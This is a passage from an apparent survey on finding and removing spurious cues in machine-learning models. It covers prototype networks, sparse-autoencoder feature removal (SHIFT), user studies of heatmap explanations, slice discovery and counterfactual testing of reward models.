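A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes, which people can view as patches from training images. A prototype for "cow" might show horns or, if the network has learned to rely on the background, grass. ProtoPDebug (Bontempelli et al., 2022) lets people correct such a network. According to *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024), people specify which prototypes the network should and should not use, and can supply their own concepts if the prototypes are hard to interpret.

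Simply deleting the grass prototype and retraining could fail, because the data still reward the network for learning another one like it. ProtoPDebug therefore stores the rejected patches and adds a forgetting loss. If $P_y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$ and $F_y$ the set of rejected patches, then with $K$ classes the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\ f\in F_y} \mathrm{act}(p,f), \qquad \mathrm{act}(p,f)=\log\frac{\lVert p-f\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p-f\rVert^2+\epsilon}.$$

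The activation is high when a prototype is close to a patch. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a prototype identical to the rejected piece of grass has an activation of 9.2. At a squared distance of 1, the activation is 0.7, so training pushes the prototype away. The formula takes the maximum over all the prototypes of the class, so the loss would rise again if a different one drifted towards the grass. A remembering loss has the opposite effect, because it is lower when prototypes stay close to patches that the person has approved.

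Every round of ProtoPDebug needs new training. Proto-RSet, which Donnelly and colleagues published in 2025, avoids this by keeping the prototypes fixed and changing only how much each one counts. It first describes the set of all weightings that perform almost as well as the best one, known as a Rashomon set. If $w^*$ is the best weighting, $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss there, and $\delta$ is the increase in loss that the user will tolerate, the set is approximately

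$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\le\delta .$$

When a person rejects a prototype, the program looks for a member of this set that gives it a weight of zero. Removing prototype $j$ increases the loss by at least $(w^*_j)^2/\big(2(H^{-1})_{jj}\big)$. Suppose the grass prototype has a weight of 2, and $H$ has 0.1 on its diagonal. If no other prototype overlaps with grass, removing it increases the loss by 0.2. If the horns prototype appears in nearly the same images, so that the off-diagonal entry is 0.09, the increase is only about 0.04, because the model can shift weight to horns. A strong spurious correlation therefore makes the cue easier to remove, provided that the network has also learned a prototype for the relevant feature. If it hasn't, the set may contain no acceptable model without grass.

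### SHIFT: removing features from a language model

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method for dealing with features that mix several meanings. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to split a language model's activations into narrower features, and a person then judges which of these are irrelevant to the task.

SHIFT was tested on a linear classifier built on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier predicted professions from short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

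The first step is to find the features that affect the classifier's answers. For each feature, Marks and colleagues estimate how much a measure $m$ of the classifier's error would change if the feature's value $a$ were set to zero:

$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \approx -\,a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

If a feature has a value of 2 and the derivative of the error with respect to it is −0.3, removing the feature would increase the error by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. In practice, the method averages the derivative over ten points between the current value and zero, which is slower but more accurate. The search returned 67 features.

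The researchers then interpreted each feature by reading texts from a general collection that activated it strongly and checking which words the language model predicted differently without it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. SHIFT set these 55 to zero. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the original biased data.

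| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of the profession, where 50% is chance. After SHIFT and retraining, the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data had no labelled exceptions to the link between gender and profession.

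Marks and colleagues also used the balanced labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and removed them. Worst-group accuracy was then 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when people judged which features to remove. When they removed 55 neurons chosen the same way, worst-group accuracy was 41.5%. They gave up on having people judge neurons because almost none were interpretable.

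The autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activations, and a cue in that remainder would not have appeared on the list as a readable feature. The researchers had also chosen gender as the cue, so they knew what to look for when they read the features. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well it works without it.

Later work has mostly automated the human step, so it uses SHIFT more to test autoencoders than to discover cues. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, but chose the features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge. Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter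 had little effect on which autoencoders scored best. Both studies used information about the known cue to select candidate features.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, report much smaller effects from an automated version. Their score is the share of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data that the removal closes:

$$S_{\text{SHIFT}} = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

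Without retraining, the results of Marks and colleagues correspond to a score of about 0.86. Gadgil and colleagues tested four pairs of professions, and their best method, which trains several autoencoders in turn on whatever the earlier ones missed, scored between 0.013 and 0.066. Both groups used the same language model, but Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 features from a single layer, whereas Marks and colleagues removed 55 from many parts of the model, so the gap does not measure the value of human judgement. It does suggest that a cue such as gender is spread over many features, and that removing the most obvious ones may have little effect.

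### Cues that people cannot point at and cues that return

Masks have the same limitation as heatmaps. They can exclude a tag or a background, but not the colour of a digit, the position of a star or a difference in brightness between two scanners. Counterexamples can handle such cues if a program can change the colour or the brightness separately, but somebody has to name the property first. Labelling counterfactuals removes the need to name it, as long as the generator can produce the change. Feedback on features also removes that need in principle, though the person must recognise brightness from a word, a patch or a set of example images.

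A cue can also come back after it is removed. The *Reproducibility study* warns that when a repair projects a cue's direction out of a network's embeddings, the earlier layers must stay frozen during any later fine-tuning. Otherwise the network can learn to represent the cue in a new direction that the projection doesn't cover. FIND limits this risk by retraining only the last layer, and ProtoPDebug by storing the rejected patches. In the SHIFT experiment, retraining on data in which gender predicted every label did not bring the cue back. Accuracy on gender fell slightly further, from 54% to 52%. A repair that leaves more of the network free to change would still need to be tested separately.

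### The work per correction and the missing users

The success on the clothing pictures came from correcting every one of tens of thousands of training images, which no person would do by hand. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that annotating explanations takes a long time and that the number of corrections a model needs is an open question. The sugar beet experiment avoided this work because one rule covered all the images. Correcting for a tag that appears in different places on a fifth of the pictures would take either many marks or a program that finds the tag. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) spreads each correction to images that look similar to save labour, though this would also spread mistaken corrections. It reports gains on standard benchmarks with less annotation, but leaves larger tests to future work.

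Most experiments avoid the labour by simulating a user who already knows the cue. Teso and Kersting assumed that corrections were correct and complete. In their test on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, a feature-selection algorithm picked a fifth of the vocabulary as the "relevant" words. Such algorithms favour words that predict the label, so this one could easily have selected a spurious word. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, notes that methods typically assume high-quality feedback.

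*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) tested the effect of worse feedback. On images with planted corner patches, incomplete masks worked about as well as correct ones, so feedback may still help when people miss part of a cue. Arbitrary masks seemed to reduce one method, RBR, to random guessing. Another, CDEP, improved the model whatever the quality of the feedback. The paper counts this as robustness, but it also means some of CDEP's benefit did not come from the user's knowledge. Without a random control, researchers could mistake that benefit for successful debugging.

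Studies with real users are small. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in two kinds of model trained on Waterbirds and on MetaShift's cats and dogs. This is closer to practice than simulating the user's judgements. However, most people can tell that a forest is not part of a bird, whereas judging whether a faint mark on an X-ray matters takes expertise, and experts' time is the hardest to get.

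## Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Several published cases suggest that they can. SpRAy showed that a network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, which nobody had suspected. Bell and Wang recount that Zech and colleagues noticed the metal token on the chest X-rays by examining heatmaps. But in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) concluded from a controlled experiment that explanations are of little use to someone who doesn't already know which cue to look for.

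*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) produced one of the largest collections of discovered cues. For each of 768 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the five internal features that contributed most to the class and showed crowd workers what each one responded to. The workers judged whether this was part of the object, a separate object or the background. If most of them placed it outside the object, the researchers counted the feature as spurious for that class. The workers had no list of cues to look for, and their judgments identified 468 of the 3,840 class-feature pairs (12%) as spurious.

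Such counts can't settle the dispute, because they leave out the cues that people missed. Prior suspicion may also have helped in some of the successes. Zech and colleagues were studying how well networks carry over from one hospital to another, so they had a reason to notice an object whose position differs between hospitals. To measure how often explanations fail, researchers need models in which they planted the cues themselves.

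### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues: a tag, a stripe and a blurred background. In one task, networks sorted hand X-rays into age groups, and the cue appeared with one group in the training data.

A model can ignore a planted cue, so the researchers first measured how much each model relied on it. They added the cue to images from the other groups and calculated the share that the model then assigned to the group linked with the cue. They called this share the spurious score. A "spurious" model had to score above 0.85 and a "normal" model below 0.1.

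The experiment covered three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, concept activation vectors (as in TCAV), and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of similarity to compare explanations. The table gives the results on the bone-age X-rays for gradient maps, which score each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the prediction. A similarity of 1 means two maps are identical.

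| Measure | Maps compared | Useful method scores | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | High | 0.65 |
| Cause for concern | The spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | Low | 0.37 |
| False alarm | The spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | Low | 0.51 |

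The blur was the hardest cue to detect, and the methods missed it even when the researchers knew it was there. Attribution maps could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it didn't, which is the error the third measure is meant to catch.

The researchers then ran a blinded study in which 200 people used explanations to decide whether they would deploy a model. They told only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Only participants who had both this warning and TCAV results rejected the spurious model. This fits how TCAV works, since it scores a concept that somebody has named. A person who knows that a tag might matter can read the score for "tag" directly, but would still have to interpret a heatmap.

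Even when a cue is conspicuous, people may hesitate to act on what a heatmap shows. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, and its attribution maps highlighted the background.

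For the user study, 54 people played the role of a quality tester at a company selling classifiers of dog breeds. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The median ratings were:

| Attribution method | Normal model | Model relying on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

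Most participants who saw the background-reliant model said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the median was the same for both models. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

### What a similarity of 0.37 means

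The 2022 experiment's user study supports its conclusion better than the cause-for-concern figure does. If gradient maps gave no sign of an unknown cue, the spurious and normal models should have produced nearly the same maps for images without the cue, with a similarity close to 1. The similarity was 0.37, so the maps differed considerably.

A similarity of 0.37 doesn't prove that the maps showed signs of a problem, because two normal models trained from different random starting weights will also produce somewhat different maps. It would be a strong sign that something was wrong with the spurious model if the similarity between normal models were typically 0.9, but it would be no evidence of the cue if that similarity were typically 0.37 too.

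Similarity scores are hard to interpret without such a comparison. In an extreme example from the 2020 study, the researchers compared each map with two versions of an ideal one. VarGrad, an attribution method, scored 0.075 against a mask that marked the whole background evenly, and 0.98 against a mask weighted by VarGrad's own map of the background without an animal. The second score is unsurprisingly high because that comparison partly matches the method with itself.

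Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared suspect models with the normal variation between models. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet with different random seeds. If $z$ is a suspect model's explanation of an image, $z_i$ is the explanation from normal model $i$, and $d$ is a measure of how different two pictures look, the suspect's anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)} .$$

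The score is the suspect's average distance from the normal models divided by the normal models' average distance from one another. If the normal models' maps are 0.50 apart on average and the suspect's map is 0.60 away from them, the score is 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary test images and counted a suspect as detected if it scored higher than every normal model.

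For four of the suspect models, the number of the correct class was printed in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images, but not on the test images. Integrated Gradients detected all four models, Guided Backpropagation detected two, and Grad-CAM detected only one. So, at least with some methods, explanations can show signs that a model relies on a cue even when the images being explained don't contain it.

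However, a person might not see that sign. Denain and Steinhardt found that the Guided Backpropagation maps of a normal model looked very similar to those of the model trained on 30% numbered images. Their test also requires a set of normal models for comparison, and someone who doesn't know the cue may have no clean data to train them on. They also wouldn't know which method to choose. Integrated Gradients, the best method for the printed numbers, detected only one of six models with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen answer. Caricatures, which draw what a layer of the network responds to, detected all six backdoors but only one of the four models with printed numbers.

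### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo and colleagues replied to the 2022 experiment with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They trained 100 models that relied on a spurious cue and 100 that didn't, then generated explanations from all of them. Instead of choosing a similarity measure to compare the explanations, they trained a classifier to tell which kind of model each one came from. If the explanations contain no information about whether a model relied on the cue, the classifier will be right about half the time. The more accurate the classifier is, the more information the explanations must contain.

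This approach also makes different kinds of explanation comparable. Similarity between heatmaps and similarity between lists of training images are on different scales, but how well a classifier separates the two kinds of model is measured on the same scale for both.

Cardozo and colleagues found that explanations often contain information about a model's reliance on a spurious cue, but often in a form people can't recognise. This contradicts the idea that explanations lack this information, but it is consistent with the user study, in which people failed to notice the fault.

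A developer can't yet use this information so easily, because the classifier learned from 200 models whose faults the researchers already knew, while a developer typically has one model with an unknown fault. A detector trained on tags and stripes would be useful in practice only if it also detected reliance on cues absent from its training data. Even then, it would show that a cue exists without identifying it.

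### Looking at images without the cue

The cause-for-concern measure uses only images without the cue. This is the least favourable case for a heatmap, because it can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Whether the test is fair depends on where the inspected images come from.

Developers often inspect images from the same source as the training data, and those usually contain the cue. Bach and colleagues found the source tag this way, on horse pictures from the collection they had trained on, and the aeroplane pictures all had padding. But if a hospital buys a finished model and tests it on its own X-rays, those images may have no token, or may have it in another place.

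When nobody suspects the cue, the model's mistakes can be more useful than its explanations. Wang and colleagues planted the same three cues and clustered the model's errors on clean X-rays. The clustering identified the affected age group every time, even when the cue was blur. This showed which class to investigate, but not what the cue was.

A second option is to generate images that contain the cue. Feature synthesis methods construct an image, or part of one, that pushes the network strongly towards a chosen class, and a person then tries to recognise the cue in it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with 12 trojans, which are associations planted in a network between a trigger and a wrong answer. For example, one network learned to call any picture containing a fork a cicada.

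Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and found much room for improvement. The best method made its changes through an image generator, which kept the synthesised features more recognisable. Because the methods don't require images with the trigger, they avoid the main difficulty of the cause-for-concern test. But the researchers knew which class each trojan caused the model to predict, and they synthesised features for that class. Someone searching an ordinary ImageNet model for an unknown cue would have 1,000 classes to try.

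### When a map marks the cue for the wrong reason

Even when the cue is in the picture, a map that highlights it may not reflect the model's reasoning. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images with a planted patch, such as a smiley face or a green star, that changed the network's answer. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch. Denain and Steinhardt describe the same results more favourably, noting that most methods found the approximate location.

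Both descriptions can be true, because a patch has many sharp edges. An edge detector has no access to the network, so it highlights the patch just as strongly when the network ignores it. If attribution maps partly respond to edges, they will tend to mark a tag whether or not the model uses it. This may help explain the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called explanatory inversion. An explanation should trace how the input leads to the output. An inverted explanation depends too much on the output and credits features that accompany the answer rather than those that produced it. For example, if a model recognises cows by their shape, an inverted explanation might credit the grass because grass usually accompanies the answer "cow".

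On artificial datasets of tables, images and text, Tan and colleagues found that two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, were prone to inversion, particularly when the data contained spurious correlations. This is a serious weakness when the user is trying to find those correlations. The team's remedy changes the input features and checks whether the prediction responds as the explanation implies, but it reduced inversion by an average of only 1.8% on the artificial data. A person who suspects a cue after seeing a heatmap should still edit the cue directly, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the horse tag onto a car.

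### Newer tests with planted cues

Some later experiments vary the strength of the cue, which is a better check than a single striking map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained networks on images of dogs, ships and cars, with a patch on a varying share of the dog images. It then put the patch on ships and used an attribution method that highlights parts of the training images. As the patch became more common in training, the networks misclassified more of the ships as dogs, and a larger share of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. An edge detector would not show this trend, because the patch looks the same however often it appears.

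In *Attri-Net* (2024), the explanations also revealed a link between a cue and a diagnosis that the researchers hadn't planted. Attri-Net is a model that provides one overall picture for each diagnosis, as well as explanations of single predictions. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays labelled with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the overall picture for that diagnosis, so a user would not have needed to pick out a suspicious X-ray first. It was also faintly visible in the picture for edema, although the researchers had not linked the text to edema. They suggest that the cue carried over because the two conditions tend to occur together.

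Other methods look for a change in what a model relies on, without requiring the user to name the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) scores how much a model's predictions depend on real concepts in the image. The researchers trained classifiers with 11 levels of a planted shortcut, from 0% to 100%. They measured a classifier's preference for the shortcut as a gap between two accuracies, which started near zero and became more negative as the shortcut grew more common. The real concepts' scores fell along with the gap, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes.

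A fall in the scores could therefore be a sign of a cue that TCAV can't detect because it isn't on the list of concepts. However, the experiment compared classifiers with different levels of the shortcut, and someone with only one classifier would need to know how high its scores should be.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) looks for unsuspected cues by comparing each prediction with a reference population. Its method works on models that take both an image and a text, and divides each prediction among the image, the text and their interaction. In a test with pictures of digits, a planted marker raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. In chest X-rays with written reports, the text's share was 71.7% before a planted hospital token raised the image's share to 77.7%. The method flagged predictions with unusual shares for a reviewer. It caught every case with a planted image cue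 and 73.8% of those with a planted text cue, with no false alarms.

This is closer to what someone with no cue in mind needs, because an unusual share is suspicious whatever caused it. But most of the reference population must lack the cue. If nearly every X-ray had the token, a large share for the image would look normal. The test groups were also small, with at most 15 inputs each. A method that wrongly flags 10% of clean inputs would still flag none in a group of 15 about a fifth of the time.

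*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test instead of a human viewer to look for cues that people can't see. Its method, OSCAR, uses three networks. The first is the model under examination, for example one that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The second does the same task but was trained on data balanced by sex, and the third predicts sex. OSCAR divides the scans into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and compares the three rankings.

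If the examined model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's more than the disease alone would explain. A partial correlation measures this. Suppose the examined model's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with the sex predictor's and 0.6 with the balanced model's, and the correlation between those two networks is 0.5. The partial correlation, which allows for the balanced model, is

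$$\frac{0.7 - 0.6\times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.5^2)}} \approx 0.58 .$$

On face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations changed with how strongly the training data linked the attribute to the label. OSCAR can therefore locate a cue that no radiologist could point out. But it needs a label for sex on the training images, so somebody must first suspect that sex is a cue. OSCAR supports the view of Adebayo and colleagues that explanations are better at confirming suspicions than at revealing unsuspected cues. It also shows that an explanation can confirm a cue that people can't see.

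### What people notice

The most encouraging user study involves a visible cue. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 242 people and a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied 15 images with the model's predictions, in three sessions, and then predicted its answers on new images without seeing any explanations. The model was wrong on half the images, so knowing how to tell huskies from wolves didn't help participants predict its answers.

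By the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without explanations. A control group that saw maps unrelated to the model reached only 61.4%, so the benefit came from the content of the maps. The participants had to work out the model's rule for themselves, so this is good evidence that heatmaps can help people learn about a cue.

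The benefit disappeared when people had a harder task, predicting how an ImageNet model would classify two species of fox. They did no better with any of the six attribution methods than without one. A heatmap can easily show that a model relies on the background, as it did in the husky test, but highlighting the fox reveals little when the difference lies in some detail of the animal.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared explanations with simply looking at the model's predictions. They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, which differed in the position of their legs. The animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also linked to the species, and the model used both to some extent. Participants judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the model:

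| What participants saw | All five attributes | Colour (relevant to the model) | Background (irrelevant to the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the model's output | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual examples | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactuals made the colour cue much easier to identify, but they also led more people to suspect the background. The image generator had changed the background slightly while changing the other attributes, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. Overall, the difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant. People who saw concepts did worse than guessing, partly because the highlighted regions usually covered the whole animal and could have indicated its colour, shape or position.

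This test was easier than discovering an unknown cue, because the questions named the attributes. Someone who had never thought of colour might have missed it even with the counterfactuals.

Explanations can also distract people from simpler evidence. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine-learning experience to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Of those who saw no explanations, 83.3% mentioned that the model's negative answers didn't change, compared with 12.5% of those who saw real attribution maps. In a second task, participants had to choose the better of two models, and even an artificial map designed to point to the answer didn't significantly improve their choices. The study was small and did not test spurious cues, but it's a reason to look at a model's predictions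 before its heatmaps.

Outside such experiments, practitioners may not use explanations at all. Yang and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work with computer vision models and took them through a scenario in which a model was failing. They overlooked certain kinds of faults and generally didn't use tools that might have helped. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* notes a related problem, that little is known about which explanations help at each step of the search. The researchers built an interactive tool that offered several kinds of explanation and let 18 practitioners choose how to combine them. This is closer to real debugging than rating a fixed set of heatmaps, because practitioners can follow up on anything odd they see.

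### When each side is right

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion holds for someone who looks at a handful of explanations from one model and has nothing to compare them with. It holds most clearly when the images lack the cue or the cue doesn't occupy a visible region of its own. The information that Cardozo and colleagues detected then helps little, because a person can't see it.

The published successes mostly arose in more favourable conditions. The tag, the token and the padding were all present in the inspected images, in areas that should not affect a model's prediction. The padding was also found by comparing many maps at once. None of these user studies gave people clusters of maps for a whole class, so their poor results don't show that SpRAy would fail if the same people used it.

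Comparing more heatmaps would probably not have exposed the blur, because the methods missed it even when the researchers knew about it. Testing the model on images from another source and examining its errors would be a better way to find a cue like that.

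## Does a discovered group or feature describe a real fault?

People who examine a model's errors can usually find a feature that many of the errors share. But that feature may have nothing to do with why the model failed, because any feature that is common in the data as a whole will also be common among the errors.

Suppose a company tests a stop-sign detector on 1,000 photographs of stop signs, 700 of which show snow. The detector finds 70% of the signs, with or without snow:

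| | Photographs | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| No snow | 300 | 210 | 90 |

Snow appears in 210 of the 300 misses, so a random sample of 20 misses will include about 14 with snow. "The detector fails in snow" describes that sample well but is false, and a reviewer can discover this only by also looking at the 490 snowy photographs that the detector got right.

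A slice discovery method could make the false description more convincing by returning, for example, 20 snowy photographs of which 18 are misses. The detector's accuracy would be 10% on this slice, although it is 70% on all 700 snowy photographs.

### How often people's descriptions are right

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They trained an ordinary network to detect objects in COCO photographs and planted no faults in it. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of misses, for a total of 40 slices and 20 random sets.

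Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 slices without knowing where they came from. For each slice, a student looked at 20 images with the misses marked, wrote one description of where the model does badly, and selected the images that fitted it. The study collected 180 descriptions, three for each slice.

To check a description, the researchers searched the test set for more images that matched it. CLIP ranked the images of the object by their similarity to the description, and the researchers kept up to 40 that fitted. If $D$ is the set of all images of the object and $\Phi$ is the set that fits the description, the accuracy gap is

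$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(D) - \mathrm{Acc}(\Phi).$$

The researchers counted a description as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. For the stop signs in snow, the gap would be 70% − 70% = 0.

Common groups need a larger difference in accuracy to meet this definition, because $D$ includes $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ makes up a share $s$ of the images, the gap equals $1-s$ times the difference in accuracy between the other images and $\Phi$. For a gap of 20 points, a group with 2% of the images needs a difference of about 20 points, while a group with 70%, like the snowy images, needs 67.

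For 44 of the descriptions, the researchers found fewer than 15 matching images and left them out. Of the other 136, 51% were correct. The share depended on the source of the slice and on how the researchers made the comparison:

| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with all images of the object | Different image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
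| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

CLIP tends to rank clear views higher, so the main check compared the matching images with 100 others that CLIP had also retrieved. For example, the network detected the broccoli in 88% of the images that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in 58% of all the broccoli images. The results in the last column come from a search that ranks images higher if they are closer to the description than to the object's name alone.

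Domino beat the random sets by a statistically significant margin in all three checks, and PlaneSpot in none. This is good evidence that Domino helps people, though the share of correct descriptions is uncertain. PlaneSpot found more of the planted blind spots in COCO photographs than Domino, so a benchmark score may not predict how well people can use a method's slices.

A slice that was easy to describe was no more likely to lead to a correct description. On average, students matched about 13 of the 20 images in the two methods' slices to their description, compared with 9 in the random sets. But the number of matching images was almost uncorrelated with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors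 within a group even when the model does well on the whole group. A clear common theme is therefore not proof that a method has found a fault.

The students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. A team could make use of this disagreement by testing each description as a candidate, but a single viewer's description is weak evidence.

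### Checking a description on more data

Finding other examples that fit a description can be difficult. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Their program, SemSlicer, uses a language model to judge whether each text fits the description. They also found that developers of the 20 most popular text projects on one evaluation platform almost always grouped examples by existing labels or easily computed properties, such as length.

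How someone gathers the examples also matters. In one test in *VISLIX* (2025), an expert using its program noticed snow in some images from a car detector's slices, searched for cars in snowy weather, and adjusted a slider so that the results included five false alarms and eight missed cars. The detector's precision on this group was 0.38 and its recall 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. These figures are weak evidence of a fault because the group is tiny and someone who sets the cut-off while looking at the errors can easily leave out successes. Choosing the cut-off before seeing the errors would make the test fairer.

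Even a confirmed gap in accuracy can have more than one cause. A detector might miss signs in snow because the snow covers part of the sign, which would make the task harder for any detector. Or it might rely on the green verges behind most signs, which snow hides. Only the second explanation involves a spurious cue, and testing it requires changing the background without covering the sign.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

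To test for reliance, researchers can add the cue, as when they pasted the horse tag onto a car, remove it, or swap it for a different one, while keeping everything else the same. These changes can give different results. Suppose a model scores photographs as $4b + a$, where $b$ is 1 for grass, 0 for a plain background and −1 for sand, and $a$ is 1 for a cow. It converts the score into a probability as before:

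| Background behind the cow | Score | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5 | 99.3% |
| Plain | 1 | 73.1% |
| Sand | −3 | 4.7% |

Removing the grass doesn't change the answer, so a test that counted only changed answers would miss the model's reliance on grass. Replacing the grass with sand reveals it, and so does recording the probability. Adding a cue can also have little visible effect if the model is already nearly certain of the answer.

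The result of an edit may depend on what replaces the cue, as with the sugar beet leaves. An image generator or language model can make more natural edits, but it may also change other features.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured this second problem in reward models. They tested whether a reward model scored film reviews differently if they started with a vowel, which should make almost no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had a language model rewrite each review to change whether it did. The language model also corrected the typos. In one case, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel had lowered the review's score by two points.

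Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property. The twice-rewritten review started with a vowel again but had no typos, and its reward was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. For a text $y$ that has the property, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ rewrite a text without and with the property.

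As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from rewriting twice stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from a simple comparison of average rewards became increasingly wrong. The proof that rewriting twice works assumes that the side effects of rewriting are similar in both directions and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the property being tested. For several widely used reward models, rewriting twice gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing averages did, so some of the apparent preference for long answers may come from the texts used in the evaluation.

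Other researchers have automated the choice of what to change. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an AI agent that proposes features an image model might rely on and tests them by editing and generating images. It then generates new images with and without the suspected feature and compares the model's scores. If the scores don't differ as expected, the agent revises its description. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings, then found that the highest scores came from pictures of a child interacting with the bear.

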